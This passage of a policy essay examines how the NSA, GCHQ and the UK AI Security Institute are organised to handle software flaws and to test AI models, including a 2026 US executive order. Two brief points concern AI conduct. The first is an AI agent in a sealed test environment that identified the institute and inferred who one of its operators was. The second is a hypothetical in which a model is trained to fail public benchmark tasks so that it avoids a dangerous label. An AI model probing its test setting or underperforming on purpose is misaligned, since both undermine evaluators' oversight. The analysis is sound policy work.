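### The Cybersecurity Directorate

The NSA partly reversed the merger after three years. Nakasone announced a Cybersecurity Directorate in July 2019, and it opened that October under Anne Neuberger. The directorate addressed the public far more than most of the agency did. In August 2020, for example, it joined the FBI in describing Drovorub, a tool that Russian military intelligence used to break into Linux computers. Two months later it listed 25 known flaws that Chinese state hackers were exploiting, so that companies could patch them first. It also set up a Cybersecurity Collaboration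 Center to work with technology companies and defence contractors.

This gave outsiders somebody to call, which answered part of Healey's complaint. The new directorate was less independent than the agency the Review Group had proposed, because it answered to the NSA's director. However, in his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, General Rudd explains that the Pentagon's chief information officer has authority over those of the directorate's activities funded by one particular security programme. The under secretary for intelligence and security oversees the NSA as a whole, including its spying. A defence official outside the intelligence chain therefore had a say in part of the defenders' work, though this was much weaker than the separation the Review Group wanted.

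The 2026 reorganisation replaces this directorate too. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, reported that the changes would begin in October. Matishak's sources said the aim is to get intelligence to battlefields faster. In September it was unclear what would happen to the Collaboration Center. The planned cybersecurity center will be the NSA's fourth way of organising its defenders in about ten years, and in all four the defenders work for the same director as the attackers.

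### One head for the NSA and Cyber Command

Since Cyber Command began work in 2010, the same officer has led both it and the NSA, an arrangement known as the "dual hat". The Review Group objected that military doctrine does not put the intelligence service in control of combat. The NSA had supported Central Command's wars in Iraq and Afghanistan without running them, and the group thought it could support Cyber Command the same way.

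Intelligence collection and cyberattack often need the same access and compete for it. A spy inside an enemy's network wants to stay hidden for years, while a commander may want to shut the network down tomorrow, which would reveal the intrusion. A single head of both organisations can decide in minutes. An article in War on the Rocks defended this arrangement partly because it speeds up such decisions, and partly because the two organisations share a limited number of very skilled people. The staffing argument is stronger now than when the article appeared. The NSA has lost nearly 2,000 people since Donald Trump returned to office, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026).

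Several former senior officials disagreed. James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, told senators it was unhealthy to subordinate the NSA to a military command. James Stavridis, a retired admiral, thought leading both the NSA and Cyber Command was too big a job for one person. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Cyber Warriors Agree on Separation of Cyber Command and NSA* adds that both men wanted the organisations to keep working closely together.

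Obama had come round to their view by December 2016. On signing that year's defence bill he wrote that the two organisations should have separate leaders, but the bill itself stood in the way. It barred a split until the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff both certified that it would not create unacceptable risks for Cyber Command's effectiveness. They also had to find that Cyber Command met a list of conditions:

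- It had the infrastructure it needed for its operations.
- It had systems to plan military operations and keep them from interfering with intelligence work.
- Its tools and weapons could achieve the effects it needed.
- It could collect intelligence and prepare the ground for its own operations.
- It could train its people, test its tools and rehearse missions.
- Its main force of cyber teams was fully operational.

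With these conditions, Congress was asking whether Cyber Command could manage without the NSA, which is a sensible military question. None of them concerns conflicts of interest, the disclosure of flaws or public trust, and they don't address the question the Review Group had raised about the NSA's defenders.

In the last weeks of the first Trump administration, officials proposed splitting the NSA from Cyber Command without the required certification. In 2022, a study led by Joseph Dunford, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs, found substantial benefits in having one person lead both organisations. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh in April 2025, which left both without a confirmed head. An acting chief ran them for nearly a year, until Rudd took over. Matishak found it unclear how the NSA's new structure would change its relationship with Cyber Command.

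If the president split the posts, the NSA's director would still judge AI models under the June 2026 order, but would no longer command the forces that want AI for cyber operations. That would remove one source of bias, but the NSA would still have its own interest in leaving flaws unpatched.

### Whether disclosure or trust changed

The published figures cannot show whether either reorganisation changed how many flaws the NSA disclosed. The agency's 91% figure dates from before the merger, and the fiscal 2023 count covers the whole government and has no earlier counts for comparison. To see any effect, an outsider would need the NSA's own yearly numbers for flaws found, disclosed and kept, from before 2016 to after 2019.

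Even those numbers would be hard to interpret, because the EternalBlue leak and the new equities charter both came between the two reorganisations. Either could have made the agency disclose more vulnerabilities, regardless of whom the defenders reported to.

In January 2020, three months after the new directorate opened, Microsoft patched a Windows certificate flaw and credited the NSA with reporting it. Neuberger told reporters that the NSA had reported flaws to Microsoft before but was newly willing to accept public credit. More credits may therefore mean only that the agency has become more open about what it already did, not that the directorate has succeeded. Public advisories are also weak evidence of success, since a warning about flaws that Chinese hackers already use hinders the NSA's own attackers relatively little.

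The evidence about trust is even weaker. The Review Group relied on conversations with experts, and Healey relied on experience and argument. Neither Inglis nor the NSA's announcement of the merger gave any measure of what companies thought. Some cooperation continued during and after the Snowden leaks. Dukes told CyberScoop that the NSA's defenders had worked with Microsoft for almost two years, between 2012 and 2014, on "pass the hash" attacks, in which an intruder logs in with a stolen scrambled copy of a password. In 2021, when the NSA had a different structure, Microsoft was still crediting it with finding flaws. A company that sells software to the government has good reasons to take such help whether or not it trusts the agency. A better test of trust would be whether companies volunteer information that the NSA's attackers could use against their customers.

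## GCHQ, its National Cyber Security Centre and the testing of Huawei equipment

Britain, too, keeps its cyber defenders and its codebreakers under one director. GCHQ opened the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in October 2016, the same year the NSA merged its two sides. The NCSC's chief executive has the final say, in all but exceptional cases, over which software flaws GCHQ keeps secret. The NCSC also oversaw the testing of network equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, the closest British precedent for an intelligence agency judging a private company's AI model.

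### Why the NCSC is part of GCHQ

Robert Hannigan, GCHQ's director when the NCSC opened, told The Cipher Brief that officials had tried various models before deciding to put the defenders in GCHQ, where the skills and data were. GCHQ had protected British communications throughout its history, and it held secret data, acquired under warrant, about what hackers were doing. It planned to combine this data with information from private companies, whose staff would sit beside its experts. Hannigan said institutions such as the Bank of England had also complained that too many parts of government gave cybersecurity advice, and that the advice was not always consistent.

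Those complaints justify having a single centre, but it could have been anywhere in government. Only the argument about skills and data supports putting it in GCHQ, and Hannigan weakened that argument a little by adding that most cyber data is unclassified and belongs to private companies.

Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, gave a different reason in 2018, which Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quotes. He argued that if the NCSC were separate, the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, but the defenders would be much less likely to see them or have a say in what happened to them. This assumes that a separate NCSC would have no right to see the flaws. In the United States, the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security vote on flaws that the NSA submits, and a British law could give an independent NCSC the same right. Levy's argument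 still has some force in practice, because American agencies mostly ignored their formal procedure in its first years, and a defender who works alongside the attackers may hear of a flaw long before it is formally submitted.

The drawback of placing the NCSC inside GCHQ is that a company asking it for help after a break-in is asking an agency that breaks into networks itself. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* quotes a committee report that found "unresolved tensions" arising from this arrangement. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, also sat on GCHQ's board.

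### The GCHQ Equities Process

GCHQ (2018) published its procedure for equities decisions for the first time on 29 November 2018, a year after the Americans published theirs. It starts from the presumption that disclosing a flaw is in the national interest. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), a watchdog led by a senior judge, inspects the process. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* describes the three bodies involved:

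- The Equities Technical Panel consists of experts from across the intelligence agencies.
- The Equity Board adds representatives of other departments "as required". Its chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC, who answers to the NCSC's chief executive in this role.
- The Equities Oversight Committee checks that the process is working and can consider cases that the board passes up. The NCSC's chief executive chairs it.

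The members weigh a flaw's intelligence value against the risk to Britain and its allies of leaving it unfixed, using much the same criteria as the American board. According to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, they review every decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence emerges. Levy said secrecy is acceptable if there is an overriding intelligence case or if disclosure could make users less safe, as it might if they had no practical way to install a patch.

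Some flaws bypass this procedure. The NCSC always discloses flaws that outsiders report to it, according to SecurityWeek. Researchers can therefore report what they find without worrying that GCHQ will turn it into a hacking tool. Flaws that a partner such as the NSA has already considered and then shared are also exempt, which is more troubling. If the NSA had shared EternalBlue with GCHQ under these rules, nobody in Britain would have had to consider the risk to English hospitals.

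The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, praised the presumption of disclosure and the promise to give vendors time to prepare a fix. But in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* it objected that nearly all the decision-makers seemed to come from the intelligence agencies. The published process does not name the other departments on the board. The alliance wanted seats for industry and non-governmental organisations.

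### Who has the last word

The American equities board settles disagreements by majority vote, while in Britain the NCSC's chief executive is the "final arbiter", as SecurityWeek puts it. In exceptional cases the chief executive may refer a decision to GCHQ's director and then, if necessary, to the Foreign Secretary.

SecurityWeek probably exaggerated the difference between the two countries when it suggested that the NSA's role as the American board's secretariat shows a greater concern for foreign intelligence, while the British put harm at home first. Being the secretariat gives the NSA no extra vote. Britain does, however, give the deciding voice to someone whose job is defence, the NCSC's chief executive. Nobody can outvote the chief executive, but that person works for the director of GCHQ, who is also responsible for its intelligence collection. A Commerce Department official on the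 American board can be outvoted, but is harder to pressure because they don't work for the NSA.

There is little public evidence on whether this has made GCHQ more willing to disclose flaws. Hannigan said the agency released "over 90 percent" of them, which is close to the NSA's figure of 91% and uninformative for the same reasons.

The best-known flaw disclosed by the British is BlueKeep, which the NCSC reported to Microsoft in 2019. It let an attacker take complete control of an older Windows computer over a network without logging in, and Microsoft considered it serious enough to patch even Windows XP, which it no longer supported. Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ’s Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, offers three possible explanations. GCHQ may have found BlueKeep and chosen to report it, used it until an adversary got hold of it, or caught an adversary using it. Weaver thinks GCHQ deserves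 credit in every case, but only in the first would it have given up a valuable secret that was still its own. In the second, it would have acted much as the NSA reportedly did with EternalBlue. Weaver asked GCHQ to reveal which explanation was true, since any adversary involved would already know.

### What the Commissioner can check

IPCO first took on this oversight at the request of GCHQ's director, according to its page *The Equities Process*. In December 2022, the UK Government's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022* made the oversight a legal duty. The minister who presented the regulations to the House of Lords said they formalised the Commissioner's existing work without widening it (Parallel Parliament, 2022).

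In 2019 inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) visited GCHQ twice, watched a board meeting and recommended changes. IPCO reported that they saw careful decisions about individual flaws but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of those decisions over time. SecurityWeek had been too pessimistic in predicting that the Commissioner could take no active part, because the law forbids jeopardising intelligence operations.

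RAND measured a 5.7% yearly chance that a given flaw would be rediscovered. If GCHQ kept ten such flaws and the discoveries were independent, the chance of outsiders finding at least one within a year would be 1 − 0.943¹⁰, or about 44%. With 20 flaws, it would be about 69%. A board that considered each flaw separately could approve keeping all 20 because each posed only a small risk.

The inspectors also wanted the Foreign Secretary to see more of GCHQ's judgements, since the minister has a legal duty to consider the security of telecommunications. Three years later, IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2022* judged that the process was working effectively and producing well-reasoned decisions. But it raised a new concern about how GCHQ, which runs the process for the whole government, dealt with flaws that other public authorities had found or acquired.

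This is more outside scrutiny than the NSA's equities decisions are known to get, but the regulations only require the Commissioner to review the process and give no veto over its results. Inspectors also need time and access. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the Equities Process among the duties IPCO had taken on without extra money, and says that its budget for 2025–26 was about 4% lower than the year before. In July 2024 the Foreign Secretary refused to show IPCO documents about certain intelligence authorisations, the first such refusal by any public authority. A new Foreign Secretary released them that September after the Commissioner made a formal demand. The documents did not concern software flaws, but the hardest equities decisions also go to the Foreign Secretary. IPCO knew what to ask for only because other papers referred to the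 documents. An inspector may have no such clue to a flaw that nobody has entered into the process.

### The Huawei evaluation centre

BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, told officials in 2003 that Huawei was interested in supplying a major upgrade of BT's network. BT chose Huawei as a supplier in 2005, but the officials did not tell ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). British officials worried that the Chinese government might use the equipment to spy on or disrupt the network. In 2010, under an agreement with them, Huawei opened a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for weaknesses in its products. The laboratory became known as the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, or "the Cell". Huawei paid for it and employed its staff, who needed British security clearance.

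The Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, objected that Huawei was in effect checking its own equipment. Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”* quotes the committee's conclusion that a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide enough assurance or to be seen to provide it. The committee wanted GCHQ employees to staff the testing centre or, failing that, GCHQ to audit the centre's work and the government to help choose its staff.

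The government chose to leave the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll. The National Security Adviser recommended this in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), partly so that the staff would keep full access to the company's equipment, code and designers. GCHQ would take a leading role in senior appointments, and a new board would supervise the centre.

The board began work in 2014. Martin chaired it, first as GCHQ's head of cybersecurity and then as head of the NCSC. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. GCHQ reviewed the technical competence of the centre's staff, and outside auditors checked whether they could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The board published a report every year, so the public could read conclusions that Huawei,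 its customers and GCHQ had all helped to reach, but could not see the source code on which they were based.

### "Limited assurance"

The early verdicts were favourable. In the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board found that the centre had provided assurance that the risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 the board could give only "limited assurance" of this, citing technical issues in Huawei's engineering processes.

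One problem was that the inspectors could not prove that the code they read was the code running on the equipment. Programmers write source code, which a tool called a compiler turns into the file that the equipment runs. If inspectors compile the source themselves and get the same file as the one on the equipment, they know they have read the right code. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that they could not reliably do this, so source code that looked safe might not match what ran in the network. The equipment also relied on another company's operating system, which was due to lose long-term support in 2020.

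The next report, published on 28 March 2019, was harsher. It found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, in a passage quoted by Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019). The board had seen no real progress on the faults from the year before. In the software for one mobile base station, the inspectors found 70 full copies of four versions of the encryption library OpenSSL. To fix a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have to find and repair every affected copy.

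The inspectors also found that some of Huawei's safety checks did nothing. The programming language C has a standard function that copies data without checking whether it fits the space available. Huawei's programmers were supposed to use a safer version that checks the size. But some files redefined the safe function's name so that it called the unsafe one and ignored the size, and anyone skimming the code would have thought it followed the rule.

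The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. Huawei (2019) announced that the report confirmed there were no "backdoors" in its equipment, but the report did not support that conclusion. The inspectors had attributed the defects they found to bad engineering, and had no reliable way to match the source code to the equipment in use.

In 2020 the board again saw too little progress to raise its level of assurance, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no ‘significant improvement’ in Huawei’s overall security practices* reports. By then ministers had decided to ban new Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks and to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. Their immediate reason was that American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, which the NCSC thought would make the equipment too hard to assess. The government had learned a good deal about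 the quality of Huawei's code from the centre's reports, but they did not determine its policy towards the company.

AI assessors face a difficulty similar to the one with the compiler. Their test results apply to the version of the model they tested, and the developer may train that model further before release or connect it to more powerful hacking tools. Assessors have to check that the released system matches the tested one, which is easier for the model itself than for the tools and safety filters around it.

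### What happened to the flaws

The centre's work gave British officials a detailed list of weaknesses in equipment that telephone companies used all over the world. In March 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from Snowden's documents, that GCHQ's closest partner, the NSA, had broken into Huawei's servers. It did so partly to find weaknesses it could exploit in the company's products, because many NSA targets used them.

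No public evidence has emerged that GCHQ used a flaw found at the Banbury centre. In the known cases, the centre reported flaws to people who could deal with them. The board's 2019 report says the centre told British network operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in 2018. During 2019 the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and operators had to take "extraordinary action" to protect their networks, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2020 Annual Report* (2020). Huawei then fixed the flaws for Britain but introduced another major problem.

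Huawei employed the staff who tested its equipment, which made it harder for GCHQ to keep the flaws they found from the company that could repair them. The Intelligence and Security Committee, worried about Huawei's influence, would have preferred GCHQ staff. That would have reduced Huawei's conflict of interest but worsened GCHQ's, because GCHQ would have learned of each flaw before Huawei did. Still, the staff had security clearances and worked independently of Huawei's headquarters, so British officials could in principle have asked them to delay telling the company about a flaw.

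The NCSC would have had a sound defensive reason for such a delay after China's two-day reporting rule took effect in 2021. Telling Huawei's headquarters about a flaw would probably also have meant telling the Chinese government, so it would have made sense to warn British operators first. An outsider who knew only that Huawei had been told late could not distinguish this from hoarding. Operators in other countries would also have had to wait, and GCHQ might have wanted to enter their networks.

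### The AI Security Institute

The British government put its main testers of AI models outside the intelligence agencies. The AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which does no spying or hacking. The institute tests leading models before release and briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) points out that the institute has no regulatory powers, so its findings do not automatically stop a release. Under the American order, by contrast, the NSA director's finding that a model is dangerous has official consequences.

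The institute publishes many of its cyber results. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at capture-the-flag challenges and much better at multi-step simulated attacks. One simulation, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, would usually take a skilled human about 20 hours. According to The Star, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other countries were interested in the Mythos evaluation, and that Britain planned to publish best practice on testing models. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so other governments cannot learn from it in the same way.

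In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published an embarrassing result about one of its own sealed test environments, where an AI agent had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures.

The institute still depends on GCHQ for some of its expertise. Its interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, and the institute has worked with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI. Beaumont's background helps him judge how much a model would help a state's hackers. It is a much weaker conflict of interest than the NSA director's, because the institute does not command hackers. But the institute may tell the rest of government more in private briefings than it publishes, and outsiders cannot tell whether GCHQ learns things from a test that the public does not.

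DSIT also has its own interests. It wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered the use of their models in public services. If these interests affected the institute's results, they would probably make it too lenient. Readers can allow for leniency, and other testers can check the published scores for it. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026) gives some reassurance because it publicised the institute's finding that AI systems were rapidly getting better at complex cyberattacks.

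Moving the tests to a civilian department leaves open what happens if a model finds a zero-day in real software during a test. GCHQ's process applies to any vulnerability known to GCHQ, so it would not begin if the institute told only the software's maker. But if the institute asked the NCSC for technical help, GCHQ would know about the flaw and might have to decide whether to keep it secret, unless the institute counted as an outside reporter. IPCO's inspectors raised a similar question in 2022 about flaws found by other public authorities. A published rule that the institute reports every flaw found in its own tests to the software's maker would settle the question for those flaws.

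## The 2026 order that made the NSA director the judge of AI models

Britain's main AI testers belong to a civilian department, and until 2026 the United States had a similar arrangement. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided the testing of AI models between a civilian institute and agencies that do classified work, with the institute in the lead. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made the NSA's director the judge of models' hacking ability.

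### The division of labour from 2024

The White House memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, a new office inside NIST, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. With the companies' agreement, the institute would run unclassified tests on leading models before and after release, checking for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. The memorandum also gave the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of how much a model could speed up cyberattacks if someone misused it.

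Every agency that tested a model had to send its results to the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If any agency found a serious danger, the institute would tell the developer. An NSA finding would therefore go through a civilian office that had run its own cyber tests and could ask about any differences in the results.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, announced a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The institute chaired it, and the members included the NSA, CISA, the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. They were to design tests and run red-team exercises together. The NSA could contribute its knowledge of hacking but did not have final authority.

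The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI was less open than later criticism of the NSA might suggest. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting of test results, and some leading developers had no agreement with it.

The 2024 arrangement also left the NSA's conflict of interest in place. The memorandum let each agency assess models for its own use, so the NSA could test a model as a danger to the public while considering it as a tool for its hackers. The memorandum called for safeguards so that nobody would mistake classified biological and chemical tests for weapons development, but it called for none for cyber tests. The United States has renounced biological and chemical weapons, so that suspicion would be false and worth dispelling.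 But it has not renounced hacking, and testing how well a model breaks into networks can help an agency that does the same.

The memorandum assigned the tests for nuclear risks to the Energy Department, which also maintains America's nuclear warheads. But a department with thousands of warheads has little use for a model that helps an amateur design a crude bomb, whereas the NSA can immediately use a model that finds zero-days.

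### The dispute of May 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 started an argument inside the administration over who should test such models. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Within days CAISI staff were told, without explanation, to remove the announcement from NIST's website, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

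*In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku in the *Washington Post*, then revealed a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger part in evaluating AI. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had proposed a large testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the NSA and the other intelligence agencies. Someone quoted in the article called the dispute a "knife fight" between Commerce and national security aides.

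National security officials argued that if a model could find and exploit flaws by itself, intelligence agencies should evaluate it before its public release. Some people in those agencies also wanted testing to be compulsory. MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026) reproduces passages of the *Post*'s report in which Commerce's side answered that CAISI had already built a testing system and hired specialists. Commerce officials also predicted that companies would stop volunteering their models and that other countries would see the tests as weaponised. A third group, close to the industry, opposed regulation by anyone.

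The prediction about companies is hard to check. Developers kept talking to the NSA after June, but by then they had seen the government force one of them to withdraw two models. The prediction about other countries is more relevant to bias, because a foreign government that has to take the NSA's word about a model may also be one of the NSA's targets. Obama's Review Group worried about the same kind of distrust in 2013.

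Some people outside the administration wanted both sides involved. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have the most capable hacking tools, but he also wanted a role for Commerce (Defense One, *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access*, 2026). Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, thought intelligence agencies should help assess models but not control the process. An AI model might also help someone make a biological weapon, which is outside the NSA's expertise.

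The Next Web reports that the draft order would have given CAISI a formal mandate, while Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* predicted that classified testing would go to the NSA and described this as a sign that the White House wanted the intelligence agencies to lead. Both accounts could be right, since the draft may have divided the work as the 2024 memorandum did. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying the order might weaken America's lead in AI. The version he signed twelve days later does not mention CAISI.

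### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a testing system together. They must consult NIST and several White House officials.

Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The 2024 memorandum covered what a model could do if someone misused it, while the new wording covers any advanced hacking ability, including ability the government might want for itself. Testers therefore have more freedom to build the benchmark around the tasks their own hackers care about, and classification makes this hard for outsiders to notice.

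The next sentence, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", is ambiguous. Grammatically, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, so the sentence might only empower the director to set it. Defense One, Hickok and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) all take it to mean that the director also decides which models cross the threshold. The Federation's paper proposes outside assessors because nobody else could catch the director's mistakes. The ambiguity makes little difference to the risk of bias, because a director who sets the threshold after seeing the scores already knows which models will cross it.

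The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other Defense Department officials, but none of them has a vote. CISA is the only agency named that exists to protect civilian networks, and the list does not include NIST. The Defense Department officials could come from Cyber Command, which the NSA's director also leads.

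Clause (b) sets out a voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building would be covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it, and can help the government choose those partners.

The 30 days give an agency a chance to gather flaws. Suppose a developer gives a model to the government on 1 September, to the trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. A router maker that is not a partner can start using the model to search its own code on 1 November, the same day as criminals and two months after the NSA could have begun. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a Trump ally who had reportedly led the opposition to that draft, welcomed the cut because it let companies comply without delaying their releases, Breaking Defense reported. The cut also shortened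 the NSA's potential head start, but it gave honest testers less time.

The same clause could prevent the government from gathering flaws, because it subjects the government's access to requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and "use". The order leaves the details to the framework, which could require testers to use a model only for evaluation and to report every flaw it finds to the software's maker. The framework could also send models to CISA or CAISI first, since the order promises access to "the Federal Government", not specifically the NSA.

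Those chosen as trusted partners can defend themselves early. The stated purpose of choosing them is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and the developer helps choose them, so the NSA cannot simply keep a model to itself. But an agency that was exploiting flaws in one company's routers would have a reason to leave that company off the list. The company would find it hard to object because the order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

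Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A severe verdict therefore cannot by itself keep a model off the market, which reduces the temptation to overstate a danger. However, the clause limits only what officials may do under section 3, and they can still use other laws.

None of the clauses addresses the risk that the NSA will judge its suppliers too leniently. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed a directive requiring the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA therefore must adopt the products that its director judges.

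### Voluntary access and a compulsory label

Only access to models is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told developers that they can decline the program but not the label. He added that the NSA decides using a classified benchmark that developers can neither see nor contest. The order's closing section supports this, since it says the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

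Once a model is on sale, the NSA can buy access and run the benchmark. Before release, it would usually need the developer's cooperation. If the developer refused, the model would probably get the label only after release, when the label is least useful as a warning.

The order attaches few formal consequences to the label. It marks models that the government would like to see early and that may be worth giving to defenders, since section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate.

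The informal consequences may be much greater. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). Commerce used its export powers, not section 3. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Commerce had apparently heard from another company that foreign adversaries could get round the models' safeguards. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June.

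The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps made the framework voluntary in name only. The two episodes are weak evidence about the NSA, because the benchmark was not due until August and the department that acted against Anthropic was the one that had argued for civilian testing. But developers now know how quickly the government can act against a model it considers dangerous, so even without formal penalties, few will ignore a finding by the NSA's director that their model is unusually good at hacking.

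### CAISI stops publishing and the framework stays secret

A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) identifies one official as National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office had proposed the intelligence-run testing centre in May. Companies could still submit models to CAISI, but outsiders lost the official test results they could most easily have compared with the NSA's verdicts.

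On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Budd (2026) praised the NSA's "world-class" expertise and asked them to let CAISI work alongside the agency on the benchmark and publish research where possible, because outside researchers build on such findings. His proposal would have restored much of the 2024 arrangement, although the NSA's director would still have made the final decision.

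The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted that the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and quoted an official who said the government did not have to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The next day officials went over the framework with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details.

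Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the briefed companies had to rely largely on memory, because they could not scan or photograph the final document, and that they still had questions about who would review their models. One source said that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that some in the industry feared firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer, because they knew too little about what they would be joining.

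On 1 September the advocacy group Protect Democracy asked a federal court to order the release of the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns about the framework, including whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models, and its published results would then not be available at release as an independent check on the NSA's verdicts.

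The testing programme leaves out open-weight models, but the NSA hardly needs it for those, since it can download and test them without anyone's permission. Section 3 does not stop the director from labelling an open-weight model a covered frontier model, but the label would achieve little once anyone could have a copy.

According to Defense One, when the NSA's deputy director asked in August for access to all the models, "access" could have meant using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or using it to test the security of classified networks. The difference matters for oversight because a company could in principle record what the NSA's testers asked the model to do on its own service, and notice if they spent their time hunting for flaws in common software, but it could do neither if the model ran on government computers.

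The intelligence side has gained more influence since then. By December Trump had chosen Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a task force on AI. VandeHei thinks the NSA's largely hidden work on AI safety almost certainly contributed to that choice.

### The case for giving the NSA the decision

Secret tests are harder to cheat. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a model counts as dangerous if it solves 60. A new model that can solve half of the tasks without having seen them should score 50. If 40 of the tasks were public and the model had memorised their solutions, it would solve those 40 and half of the other 60, for a score of 70. A developer who wanted to avoid the dangerous label could instead train the model to fail the 40 public tasks, and it would score 30.

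This is a good argument for keeping the tasks secret, but a civilian tester such as CAISI could do that too, publishing only the scores and a general description. Classification is more clearly necessary for tasks that are based on intelligence about foreign hackers or would reveal which attacks the government can detect. Classification protects the tasks only if testers run the model on computers that the developer cannot see into, so keeping the benchmark secret from the developer conflicts with letting the developer watch the tests.

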